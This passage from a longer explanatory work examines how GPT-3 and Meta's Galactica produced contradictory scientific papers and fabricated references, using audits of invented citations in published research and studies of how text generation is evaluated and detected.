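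When precision and recall are close, F1 is only slightly below their midpoint. For example, if precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.66, the midpoint is 0.73 and F1 is 0.72. So a guess slightly below the midpoint will often be correct, and GPT-3's training text probably contained many tables that listed precision, recall and F1 side by side.

The columns are worse than the rows, because all ten generated articles have identical scores, while real scores would normally vary between articles. GPT-3 had probably fallen into a repetitive loop, as GPT-2 often did under greedy decoding.

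The scores for the human-written articles do vary, but their averages are off:

| | Average in the table | Average calculated from the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.68 | about 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.73 | about 0.72 |

Rounding can't explain the difference in recall. Rounding each row to two decimal places changes their average by at most 0.005, and rounding the average can add another 0.005. Rounding can therefore produce a gap of at most 0.01, and the gap in recall is about twice that. The gap in F1 is small enough that rounding might explain it.

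F1 also has a complication that recall does not. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that researchers average it in two ways. Some take the mean of the separate F1 scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}$$

Others first average precision and recall, and then calculate a single F1 from the averages $\bar P$ and $\bar R$:

$$\frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

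The second formula never gives a lower result than the first, and Opitz and Burst show that the two can rank programs differently. Neither formula gives 0.73 from the rows in this table.

The pattern resembles the difference between local and global coherence on a very small scale. GPT-3 needed two numbers from the same row to write a correct F1, but every number in a column to write a correct average.

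Even correct averages would not have rescued the table, because precision and recall don't fit the evaluation in the abstract. That evaluation compares the quality of articles, which would produce ratings or preferences. Precision and recall count right and wrong decisions, such as whether a detector flags a generated text. If a detector makes one decision about one generated article, its recall for that article is either 1 or 0:

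$$\frac{1}{1+0}=1\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0}{0+1}=0$$

Recall would be undefined (0/0) for a human-written article, because there is no generated text to find. Yet the table lists an average recall of 0.68 for human-written articles.

A researcher could score a single article as a fraction, for instance by calculating the share of its words that also occur in a reference article. But the paper would then have to name the reference, and the score would measure overlap rather than quality.

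The discussion section contradicts itself about both the grammar and the quality of the generated articles, so it is unclear what the results were. At least one of its statements about quality must also conflict with the abstract, which rates the articles as equal to human work. Mixed results are normal in research, and a real discussion might report that the grammar was good in most articles and poor in a few, or that fluent articles had weak arguments. GPT-3 had no results on which to base such distinctions, and may have been following the usual form of a discussion, which praises the method and then lists its limitations.

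### Faults of the model and faults of the procedure

The way Ayache and Omand used GPT-3 probably caused some of these problems. If a query for one section doesn't include the earlier sections, the model has no information that the method is already an LSTM. A person who had seen only the abstract and the section heading might also choose a different algorithm. The GPT-2 system mentioned earlier, in which separate models wrote the abstract, introduction and conclusion, had the same problem.

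The table below gives the most likely source of each fault, assuming each section came from a single query. If Ayache and Omand joined pieces of several outputs within a section, more of the faults are due to the procedure.

| Fault | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The method changes between sections | Separate queries |
| The method changes within a section | GPT-3 |
| The abstract has one generated article and the table has ten | Separate queries |
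| The scores don't suit a comparison of quality | Either |
| All ten generated articles have the same scores | GPT-3 |
| The averages don't match the rows | GPT-3 |
| The discussion contradicts itself on grammar and quality | GPT-3 |
| The article misdescribes the dropout paper and cites a lemma that isn't there | GPT-3 |

The limited context window can't explain the conflicting numbers in the table or the conflicting sentences in the discussion. Both the table and the discussion are short enough to fit in the window, so the model's input could have included the earlier numbers and sentences when it generated the later ones.

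The two researchers chose to ask GPT-3 for the results of a study that never took place, which made the whole task harder. If they had put a table of real results in the prompt, GPT-3 could have copied the numbers instead of making them up, though it might still have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Deciding the structure beforehand did help with the order of the sections, which by some definitions is enough for coherence. In a human test for *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation* (2022), participants labeled each section of an article by type and judged whether the order made sense. They were told to accept a well-ordered article even if it contained repeated sentences or "obviously wrong numbers". Ayache and Omand's article could do well on such a test despite having six methods.

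A single comic article can show that GPT-3 produced these faults, but not how often. The researchers chose which outputs to keep, and they may have favored contradictory ones because they are funnier, but they may equally have discarded worse ones. The article also doesn't show whether a careful user could have got a consistent paper from GPT-3 by including as much of the earlier sections as would fit in each prompt. Testing that would require generating many texts, some with the earlier sections in the prompt and some without.

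### Writing with and without the earlier sections

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, made nearly this comparison with GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model. GPT-4o rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words at a time, so they first had it draw up a plan with a main point and a word count for each part. It then wrote the parts in order, and each prompt contained the original request, the plan and everything written so far. This raised the maximum length to about 20,000 words. In another version, the model wrote the parts in parallel, without seeing the others.

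They used 120 writing requests in Chinese and English, and applied the method to those that asked for at least 2,000 words. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, scoring each text out of 100 for quality:

| Length requested | Earlier parts in the prompt | No earlier parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000–4,000 words | 90.2 | 85.6 |
| 4,000–20,000 words | 87.5 | 80.9 |

Leaving out the earlier text lowered quality in both groups, and more so for the longer texts. Coherence was particularly affected, falling by 6%. This supports the view that separate queries caused some of the problems in 2022. How much they contributed remains unclear, because GPT-4o wrote far better than GPT-3 and had a detailed plan in both versions. The judge also gave only a general impression of each text and did not check whether the numbers agreed.

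Including the earlier text did not fully solve the problem either. Bai and colleagues found that the texts occasionally repeated earlier points or summarized too often. Coherence and clarity were about 2% lower than when GPT-4o wrote everything at once, although those texts were often much too short, and short texts are easier to keep consistent.

Some systems from 2026 still write sections separately, because it is faster or keeps prompts short, but they add a step to connect them. In *SearchArt* (2026), a program for writing research reports, the model writes the chapters in parallel, each from its own instructions and evidence. It then revises all the drafts together to improve the logic and make the style uniform. Ordinary code builds the reference list from stored records of the sources, so every reference number leads to a real item of evidence. A sentence could still misdescribe the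 evidence it cites, as GPT-3 did with the dropout paper.

*RH-RAG* (2026) generates the sections in order, using two summaries in place of the full earlier text. One covers the previous section in a sentence or two, to smooth the transition. The other covers the whole document so far, including its key facts, and a small language model updates it after each section. If this second summary had noted that the method was an LSTM, GPT-3 probably wouldn't have switched to an actor-critic algorithm. But the model may still contradict details the summary omits, for example by generating a new sample size in a later section.

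## GPT-3's paper about itself, and invented references

Ayache and Omand's article was a joke about a study that never took place. Three months later, in June 2022, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who studies the use of AI in psychiatry in Gothenburg, Sweden, and her adviser, Steinn Steingrimsson, posted a GPT-3 paper as a preprint and also sent it to a journal. *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?* lists GPT-3 as its first author. Because its subject was GPT-3, the paper didn't require an invented experiment, as the joke article had. But it needed correct facts about GPT-3 and references to support them, and GPT-3 got both wrong.

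### Five hundred words, with references

Thunström describes the experiment in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*. She first asked GPT-3 for a 500-word academic thesis about GPT-3, with scientific references and citations in the text. She watched "in awe" as the text appeared, and thought it looked like the introduction to a fairly good publication. She and Steingrimsson then prompted GPT-3 for an introduction, methods, results and discussion. They agreed to go no further than the third output, and not to edit the text or pick out the best parts. GPT-3 produced the paper in two hours.

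They chose the topic for two reasons. Researchers had written much less about GPT-3 than about Alzheimer's disease, for example, so the model had less to draw on, and mistakes about GPT-3 would do less harm than mistakes about an illness. Thunström added that a paper with errors would still show that GPT-3 could write about itself. By that standard, almost any readable text on the subject would count as a success.

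The journal's submission form required a surname for the first author, and Thunström entered "None". The form also had a question about whether all authors consented, so she prompted GPT-3 with it, and the model output "Yes".

At least one journal rejected the paper after review. *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a January 2023 Nature news article by Stokel-Walker, reports that a second journal then accepted the paper with GPT-3 as an author. Thunström had by then rewritten it to meet the reviewers' requests, so the acceptance is poor evidence for the quality of GPT-3's own text. She and Steingrimsson also published a follow-up in 2023, for which a newer version of GPT-3 wrote a review of research on sleep loss. Its journal accepted the follow-up with GPT-3 as an author, then asked them to remove the name because the publisher had ruled out AI authors.

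### What GPT-3 wrote about GPT-3

The technology writer Alberto Romero went through the opening paragraph in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. It is only five sentences long, and most of what it says about GPT-3 is false:

| GPT-3's text | The facts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 is a platform on which developers train and deploy AI models | GPT-3 is itself a trained model, and it generates text |
| Some have called it a "game changer" (O'Reilly, 2016) | OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 |
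| Its uses include image recognition | GPT-3 takes only text as input |
| It has shown potential to improve on existing methods in each use (Lee, 2016) | The year is again impossible, and the text names no method or result |

There may well be a 2016 publication on machine learning by someone called O'Reilly, but it can't support a sentence about GPT-3.

The paragraph is coherent. Each sentence follows from the one before, and a general machine-learning platform could be useful for recognizing images. A reader who had never heard of GPT-3 would find no contradiction in it. A careful reader could find errors in the prostate cancer abstract and the joke article without outside knowledge, but to find the errors here, the reader has to know something about GPT-3 or look up the references.

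The abstract has fewer errors because it is vaguer. It describes GPT-3's accounts of itself as "clear and concise" but doesn't mention their accuracy. It calls this an advance over earlier systems without naming one, and says the benefits of such writing outweigh the risks without listing either. Romero quotes the preprint's own admission that some of the later text "lacked depth".

Much of the press was kinder. Thunström's Scientific American article originally included the phrase "well-grounded references", which The Independent's *Scientist makes AI write academic paper about itself* repeated. The Scientific American article no longer includes the word "well-grounded". Futurism's *Paper Chaser* referred to "effective citations in appropriate places". The places were appropriate in that the citations came at the ends of sentences that needed support.

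The two researchers have a reasonable defense. They used short, simple prompts with no fine-tuning or worked examples, and Romero acknowledged that this held GPT-3 back. They limited how much they selected among its outputs, and Thunström wrote that the paper might turn out to be a cautionary tale. An academic reader whose post on an Athabasca University site shares the preprint's title (*Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?*) found the text "a bit repetitive, a bit shallow" but about normal for 500 words, and called the experiment conceptual art.

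Thunström and Romero disagreed mainly over what better prompting could achieve. Thunström thought that training and more specific prompts could get an adequate academic paper out of GPT-3. Romero thought they could not, because a model like GPT-3 cannot reliably distinguish its true statements from its false ones. The follow-up on sleep partly supports both views. When the researchers asked whether the review was ready for a journal, GPT-3 answered yes, although the reference list contained invented papers. When they asked which references were inaccurate, it identified only some of them.

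### Choosing among outputs

GPT-3 gives a different text each time a person repeats a prompt, unless the settings make it always take the most probable token. A person can therefore generate several versions and keep the best. Suppose that a share $q$ of outputs read well and that the outputs are independent. The chance of getting at least one good output from $k$ attempts is

$$P=1-(1-q)^k$$

If one output in ten reads well, ten attempts yield a good one 65% of the time, because $1-0.9^{10}=0.65$. The effect is much larger for a paper with several sections:

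| Outputs per section | Chance of a good section | Chance that all four sections are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 18 | 85% | 52% |

The model is the same in every row. Only the number of discarded texts changes, and a reader of the finished paper never sees those. (Choosing each section separately also does nothing to stop the sections from contradicting one another.)

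The limit of three outputs was therefore stricter than Ayache and Omand's selection by hand, but it still left some room for choice. If a person can reject two outputs, a model that writes well a tenth of the time will appear to do so about a quarter of the time.

Selection can also happen before a person sees anything. A setting in OpenAI's programming interface, "best of", generates several outputs and returns only one. According to OpenAI, it returns the output with the highest log probability per token. For an output of $n$ tokens that is

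$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

In the sleep follow-up, the researchers took GPT-3's first output, but with this setting at 5, the program had already chosen each "first" output from five. The table doesn't apply to this kind of selection, because the program picks the most predictable text, which may not be the best or the most accurate.

Thunström's experiment inspired the writing coach Thomas Basbøll to have GPT-3 write a short essay about a sleep researcher, using a "best of" setting of 18. In Inframethodology's *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* he published the settings, prompts and outputs in full so that readers could see which words were his.

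All this makes "minimal human input" hard to interpret. Thunström and Steingrimsson wrote few of the words, but they chose the subject, sections, prompts and settings, and decided when an output was good enough. A person who picks one text out of ten contributes a judgment of what good scientific writing looks like, which GPT-3 was bad at making. Authors can make a claim of minimal human input easy to check by stating how many outputs they generated and publishing the ones they rejected.

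### Why the false references look right

Basbøll's essay cites a 2018 article in Science that does not exist, attributed to a sleep researcher called Rosalind Doris and her colleagues. GPT-3 supplied a title, volume, issue and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article). The DOI is real, but it belongs to a review of a book called *Where the Animals Go*.

GPT-3 generated references one token at a time, like the rest of its text, with no list of publications to consult. References follow a regular pattern: surname, initials, year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal that publishes such work, and some numbers. A model can learn this pattern very well from its training text, but only a tiny fraction of the combinations that fit it are real. If a model gets each of a reference's six parts right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole reference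 is correct $0.9^6$, or 53%, of the time.

This happened in the follow-up on sleep. GPT-3's text cited "Chee et al., 2004", and the researchers had it produce the reference list three times as they revised the paper. GPT-3 placed the article in the *Journal of Sleep Research* the first time, *NeuroImage* the second and *Sleep Medicine Reviews* the third, with a different title each time. Someone copying from a record would have given the same details throughout. The researchers checked the final list of 23 references and judged six to be completely made up. Four more were real works with the wrong authors, and most of the others had the wrong year.

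Thunström's first prompt also demanded references. A text without any would have been an unlikely continuation, whether or not GPT-3 had suitable sources to offer. (Galactica, the subject of the next section, had special training in predicting citations.)

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that some falsehoods follow from predicting text well. Their example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, and where. No rule determines whether such a sentence is true, so a model can get the fact only from its training text. Assume that each training document contains one fact of this kind, and consider the share of documents whose fact appears nowhere else:

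$$\widehat{MF}=\frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{number of documents}}$$

This share is a good estimate of how often a further document would contain a new fact. If the share is 20%, a model whose probabilities match real frequencies has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in its training text. It can't distinguish new truths from the far more numerous falsehoods of the same form, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

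Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must invent the titles of papers, since a published paper usually appears many times in the training text, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. They suggest that a model may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles. This makes fabricated references an easier problem to solve than false claims about everyday events, such as what someone ate for lunch. A program can avoid many fabricated references by consulting a database as it writes.

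Later models still invented references. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

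### Invented references in published papers

Fabricated references have since become a problem for journals. Maxim Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026.

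Fabrication is much rarer per reference than per paper, because a paper has dozens of references. Of the 97.1 million references that the audit verified, only about 1 in 24,000 was fabricated. Some papers have several fabricated references, so fewer than 57 in 10,000 papers are affected. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts the share at one paper in 277 in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

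The program compared each reference with the record for its identifier, then searched four databases for those that didn't match. It counted a reference as fabricated if no database had it. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the program's precision was 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven was wrong. Topaz and colleagues noted that language models may not be the only cause of the increase. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, may have become more active, and the archive may have changed which journals it includes. The worst cases look like a language model's work. In one surgical paper from 2025, 18 of the 30 references were invented, all on the paper's narrow topic and under the names of real urologists.

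A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher rate. It searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint archives. The search program had always missed some real references, so the audit used the miss rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. The excess for PubMed Central was 27 per 10,000 references (0.27%) in August 2025. The Lancet audit's rate for the end of 2025 works out to about 1.3 per 10,000, roughly a twentieth of that.

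Much of the gap probably comes from what each audit could detect. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the references verified for The Lancet all had a DOI or a PubMed number, and an invented reference may have neither. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their method can't show which individual ones are fabricated. They consider their estimate a lower bound, but it could be too high if the databases have become slower to list new work.

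Errors in detecting fabricated references can easily exceed the number of real fabrications. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in recent surveys of AI research were fabricated. Reading the references from the papers' source files instead lowered the figure to about 0.14%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the false references were spread across many papers, with few in each, and tended to credit already prominent authors. The second finding fits how a model generates references, since it is likely to produce names that appear often in its training text.

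Experts in language models have published such references too. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 of them from a leading AI conference. Their company, GPTZero, scanned 4,841 papers with a tool it sells and found the references in 53 of them, or about 1%. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some of the references should have been easy to spot, such as one by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Other references combine details from real papers. One takes the title of a real paper on predicting clicks and attributes it to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, with the year and conference of the paper in which they introduced Adam, the training method mentioned earlier.

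Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as partly real. Ansari also suggests that a model copied one of them from an erroneous preprint in its training data, because the preprint contains the same false reference. But the preprint is probably an earlier draft of the conference paper in which the reference was found, since both use the distinctive name NFL-BA and cover the same subject.

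The problem is growing at other conferences too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. Far more authors now use language models, so these counts aren't evidence that newer models invent references more often than GPT-3 did. But many authors and reviewers evidently don't look references up. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, and the published versions kept 85% of those references. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

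## Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned mostly from web pages, which might explain their muddled science. Meta came close to testing this idea in November 2022, when it released Galactica, a family of language models trained almost entirely on scientific material. The largest has 120 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), who developed Galactica, hoped that such models would eventually write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes.

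### The training text

The training text contained 106 billion tokens:

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 83.0% |
| Computer code | 6.9% |
| Reference works, such as Wikipedia and textbooks | 6.5% |
| Databases of compounds, proteins and the like | 2.0% |
| Filtered web pages | 1.0% |
| Example tasks and other text | 0.5% |

The team dropped whole fields, including psychology, economics and history, from one large collection because of concerns about quality. They also dropped papers from journals whose articles were rarely cited. They trained the models on the full text about four times over.

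Galactica's training data included 48 million papers, but about 40 million of these were abstracts only. The other 8 million or so were full texts, averaging roughly 9,000 tokens each. Galactica's context window was 2,048 tokens, so the model never processed a typical full paper at once. It could learn what methods sections and conclusions look like, but it had little opportunity to learn how a paper's methods limit its conclusions.

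Taylor and colleagues also added special tokens to the text. One pair surrounds each citation and encloses the title and first author of the cited work, so a user can request a reference by ending a prompt with the opening token. Another pair surrounds step-by-step working, because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token. One example is the problem of finding the force, beyond the needle's weight, needed to lift a 35 mm needle off the surface of water. The working contains the formula for surface tension, its rearrangement, and the result, 0.0728 × 2 × 0.035, or 0.0051 newtons. Worked examples made up fewer than one in 10,000 training tokens.

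Galactica could write a long document from a title alone, without a special token. All its training text used the same simple markup, so a title looked like the start of a document, and the model continued it as an article, a survey or a lecture. The GPT-2 abstract generator had worked in much the same way.

### Results on short answers

Galactica was good at recalling formulas. The largest model wrote 68.2% of 434 equations correctly when given their names, compared with 49.0% for a 2022 version of GPT-3. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, where guessing would score about 25%, it got 35.8% right when it answered directly and 41.3% when it wrote out its working first. On MATH, a set of harder problems, it scored 20.4%, while Google's much larger PaLM scored 8.8%. These results were strong for 2022 but are low by today's standards.

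The team compared Galactica's citation predictions with the results of search programs that look up papers in an index. In two of the three tests, the model had to name the paper that introduced a concept. In the third, it received a passage from a real paper and had to supply the work cited next.

| Test | Largest Galactica | Best search program |
|---|---|---|
| 644 machine-learning concepts | 51.9% | 30.9% |
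| 110 concepts from other fields | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| 1,869 citations in arXiv papers | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Even when a search program is wrong, it returns a paper that exists. A language model may invent one, as GPT-3 did. Taylor and colleagues measured how often this happened with a smaller Galactica of 6.7 billion parameters, asking it for the sources of machine-learning methods:

| Citations of the paper in the data | Correct | Real but wrong | Invented |
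|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0% |

The team also tried giving each paper a code in place of its title. For papers cited once, this cut the share of invented references from 54.5% to 3.5%, but correct answers fell from 13.8% to 1.8%, and nearly all the remaining answers were real papers but the wrong ones. The team kept the titles, and did not publish the share of invented references for the largest model.

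Training on carefully selected text did little to make Galactica more truthful in general. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions, the largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, a general model from Meta. Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that poor training data was not the only reason language models do badly on the test.

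None of these tests measured long text. The longest answers the team scored were short descriptions of proteins, and it scored them only on how much their wording overlapped with a reference description. The team does remark in the appendix that longer written-out working was more likely to contain a mistake.

### Three longer samples

The appendix also contains an encyclopedia article, the start of a survey and the start of a lecture, but gives no scores for them. They are more coherent than Ayache and Omand's GPT-3 article. The encyclopedia article is about multi-head attention, a component of modern language models, and stays on that topic throughout. Its main formula is correct, and both of its references exist.

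However, the article defines attention in general and then defines "scaled dot-product attention", a particular kind, in almost the same words, so a reader never learns what is scaled. It also gives sizes for the query, key and value matrices that make sense if each column is one item, but the formula just below them works only if each row is one item. Someone who programmed the method from this article would get an error or a wrong result.

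The survey is about self-supervised learning, which it defines as learning from a task that a program can generate automatically from unlabelled data. It later counts multi-task learning as an example, saying that a network learns better features from several tasks at once. That reason is unrelated to the definition, and multi-task learning often uses data that people have labelled. The survey also cites "Caruana, 2017" for an idea that Rich Caruana published in the 1990s.

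These are the same kinds of faults as GPT-3's, but milder. However, the developers selected the samples, so typical output may have been worse.

### The public demonstration

Papers with Code, the Meta team behind Galactica, opened a website on 15 November 2022 where anyone could try the model. Its launch post, reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, advertised that Galactica could "generate Wiki articles" and summarize academic literature. The same day, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to a passage that Hasnain quotes.

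Meta took the website down on 17 November after an outcry over false and offensive output, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts. The models stayed available for download.

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, missed the website and tested one of the smaller downloadable models. She gave it the start of a sentence about the number of spacecraft flybys of Pluto, and the model completed it with the claim that Pluto had had more flybys than any other body in the solar system. It then gave a date in September 2015 for the spacecraft New Horizons and added that this craft had made 17 flybys, including a pass at 3.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The spacecraft's name and the year are right, and the sentences read like an encyclopedia. But New Horizons passed Pluto only once, in July 2015, and no other spacecraft has visited. Pluto never comes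 closer to the Sun than about 29 times the Earth's distance.

Shane also prompted the model about how many giraffes have flown on a lunar mission. It gave a total of 28, with 15 on the Moon and 13 on Mars. In the next sentence, it changed the split to 17 and 11. Both splits add up to 28, but they contradict each other.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, gave Galactica a title about reconstructing clothed 3D figures from images. A post reproduced by Stuff shows that Galactica responded with a reference to a paper and a code repository that did not exist, and attributed it to a real person.

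### The case against Galactica and the defense

Black objected that the answers were wrong or biased every time but "sounded right and authoritative", according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. Readers often judge a technical text partly by its form because they can't check every statement in it, and Galactica could supply formulas, section headings and citations whether or not the content was sound. Black predicted that such text would slip into real scientific submissions, according to The Decoder.

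Two other researchers, Snoswell and Burgess, tested the model on their own fields. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, published in The Conversation, they describe output that had the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. GPT-3 made a similar error in the joke article, where it switched between machine-learning methods.

LeCun defended Galactica as a tool to help scientists write papers and complained that people had been "casually misusing" it. Galactica's website had carried four disclaimers about false output. The developers' description of the model on Hugging Face, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, also warns against using it in products without safeguards.

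The complaint about misuse is fair for some of the prompts, such as the one asking how many giraffes have been to the Moon. Scientists don't need to ask that, and a model that only continues text tends to accept a false premise. Shane replied that people have to name what they are looking for, so a tool that finds it whether or not it exists is a poor guide. She also asked questions from fields she knew, and the model gave the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which she put at roughly a billion times too high. Typing in a title to get an article was not misuse, since the launch posts had invited people to do it.

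Galactica works better as a writing aid for small tasks than for whole articles. A scientist can look up a suggested reference in a minute, and for well-known papers the suggestion would often be right. But scientists are more likely to need help with obscure papers, and for these, more than half of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's references were made up. A whole article is harder to check because a disclaimer doesn't show where any errors are, so the user has to work through every definition and number. Someone able to find the conflict between the matrix sizes and the formula could probably have written the article unaided.

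The critics' evidence doesn't show how often Galactica was wrong. The Decoder reports that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, judged 85% of a generated article about himself to be incorrect, but that is one article, and people tend to post the worst examples they find. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica made up less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores weakly support her claim, but the team had no comparison with other models for generated articles.

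On the main question, the critics have the better case, and the developers largely agreed with them. They wrote on Hugging Face that training on a high-quality academic corpus "does not prevent" false output, especially on less-cited topics. Training on scientific text clearly improved the recall of equations and famous papers. It may also have helped the longer samples stay on their subject, but they still contained contradictions. The team had also mixed example tasks into the training text, so it could not separate the effect of those tasks from that of the papers.

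### What the team said later

Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica was a research project and that Meta had probably misjudged people's expectations. She said nobody was meant to use it to write their papers, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's launch post. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get access.

Ross Taylor, first author of the Galactica paper, said in a November 2023 statement quoted by Willison (2023) that a team of eight had been "overstretched" and had released the demonstration "without checks". They had wanted to see what scientists would ask, partly to use the questions in further training. He conceded that they should have known better.

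Taylor gave a more specific explanation in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a 2026 talk with Chengxi Taylor. He argued that Galactica and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks later, were both built on good models. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on people's judgments of its answers, he said, while Galactica only continued whatever text it received. When asked, Galactica could write a report on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

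Taylor called the two launches a kind of natural experiment. The comparison is loose because the systems also differed in their training text and in how people used them, and ChatGPT made things up too. Further training of this kind can teach a model to refuse the request about crushed glass, but the two launches provide no evidence on whether it also makes a long article consistent.

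## Marking the errors in GPT-3's prose

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, a method for judging many texts consistently to find out how often GPT-3 made each kind of mistake. Trained readers mark each faulty passage in a paragraph and choose a category for the fault. The paragraphs were news rather than science, but the categories cover many of the faults in the generated papers, including contradictions and bad arithmetic.

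### The limits of word overlap

The older way to score generated text comes from machine translation. BLEU, the best-known measure, compares a program's output with a reference text written by a person. For each length $n$, $P_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The usual version combines lengths one to four:

$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(P_1P_2P_3P_4)^{1/4}$$

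The factor $b$ lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "Melatonin had no effect on sleep in adults with insomnia", and a program writes "Melatonin had an effect on sleep in adults with insomnia". The four shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7, so the score is 0.71 out of 1. Another program writes "The hormone did not help insomniacs to sleep longer". This sentence has nearly the same meaning as the reference, but the only word in common is "sleep", so it scores 0.

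The problem is smaller in translation, where the original text fixes the meaning and limits the choice of words. An open-ended prompt allows many good continuations that have almost no words in common. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), a person suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down, while the program's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the program's scores 0 for word overlap.

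Liu and colleagues also compared BLEU with people's ratings of such replies. On Twitter conversations the correlation was 0.34, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system it was 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero. When they split the human judges into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the judges shared an idea of what makes a good reply.

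*OpenMEVA* (2021) found that measures that need no reference text did better on stories than those that do. But even the best correlated only weakly with human judgment, and they were poor at detecting conflicting plots. People can also rate each text as a whole, but a rating of 3 out of 5 could mean clumsy grammar throughout or one serious contradiction in otherwise good prose.

### Telling GPT-3 from a person

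Many researchers therefore asked people the simpler question of whether a person or a machine had written the text. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 and smaller models write articles of about 200 words from the headlines and subtitles of 25 real news stories. About 80 Americans per model then judged a mixture of real and generated articles. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model but only 52% for the full GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Participants got 86% right when the articles came from a deliberately bad model, which shows that they were paying attention. GPT-3's articles of about 500 words gave the same 52%.

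An article can pass this test without being coherent. The one that fooled the most people, with only 12% of judgments correct, is about a split in the United Methodist Church. According to its subtitle, opponents of gay marriage will form a new denomination, which the first sentence describes as conservative. Later in the same paragraph, however, the people who leave are those who opposed stricter rules against gay clergy and same-sex weddings. Most readers evidently didn't notice the contradiction or didn't take it as a sign that a machine wrote the article.

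In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) studied how people judge whether a text was written by a person or a machine. They showed 780 online workers stories, news articles and recipes, each cut to a little over 100 words. The workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. In a sample of their explanations for the GPT-3 test, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Different workers cited the same feature, such as formality, as evidence for opposite answers.

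Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training with new workers:

| Training | Accuracy on GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Advice on which features to look for | 52% |
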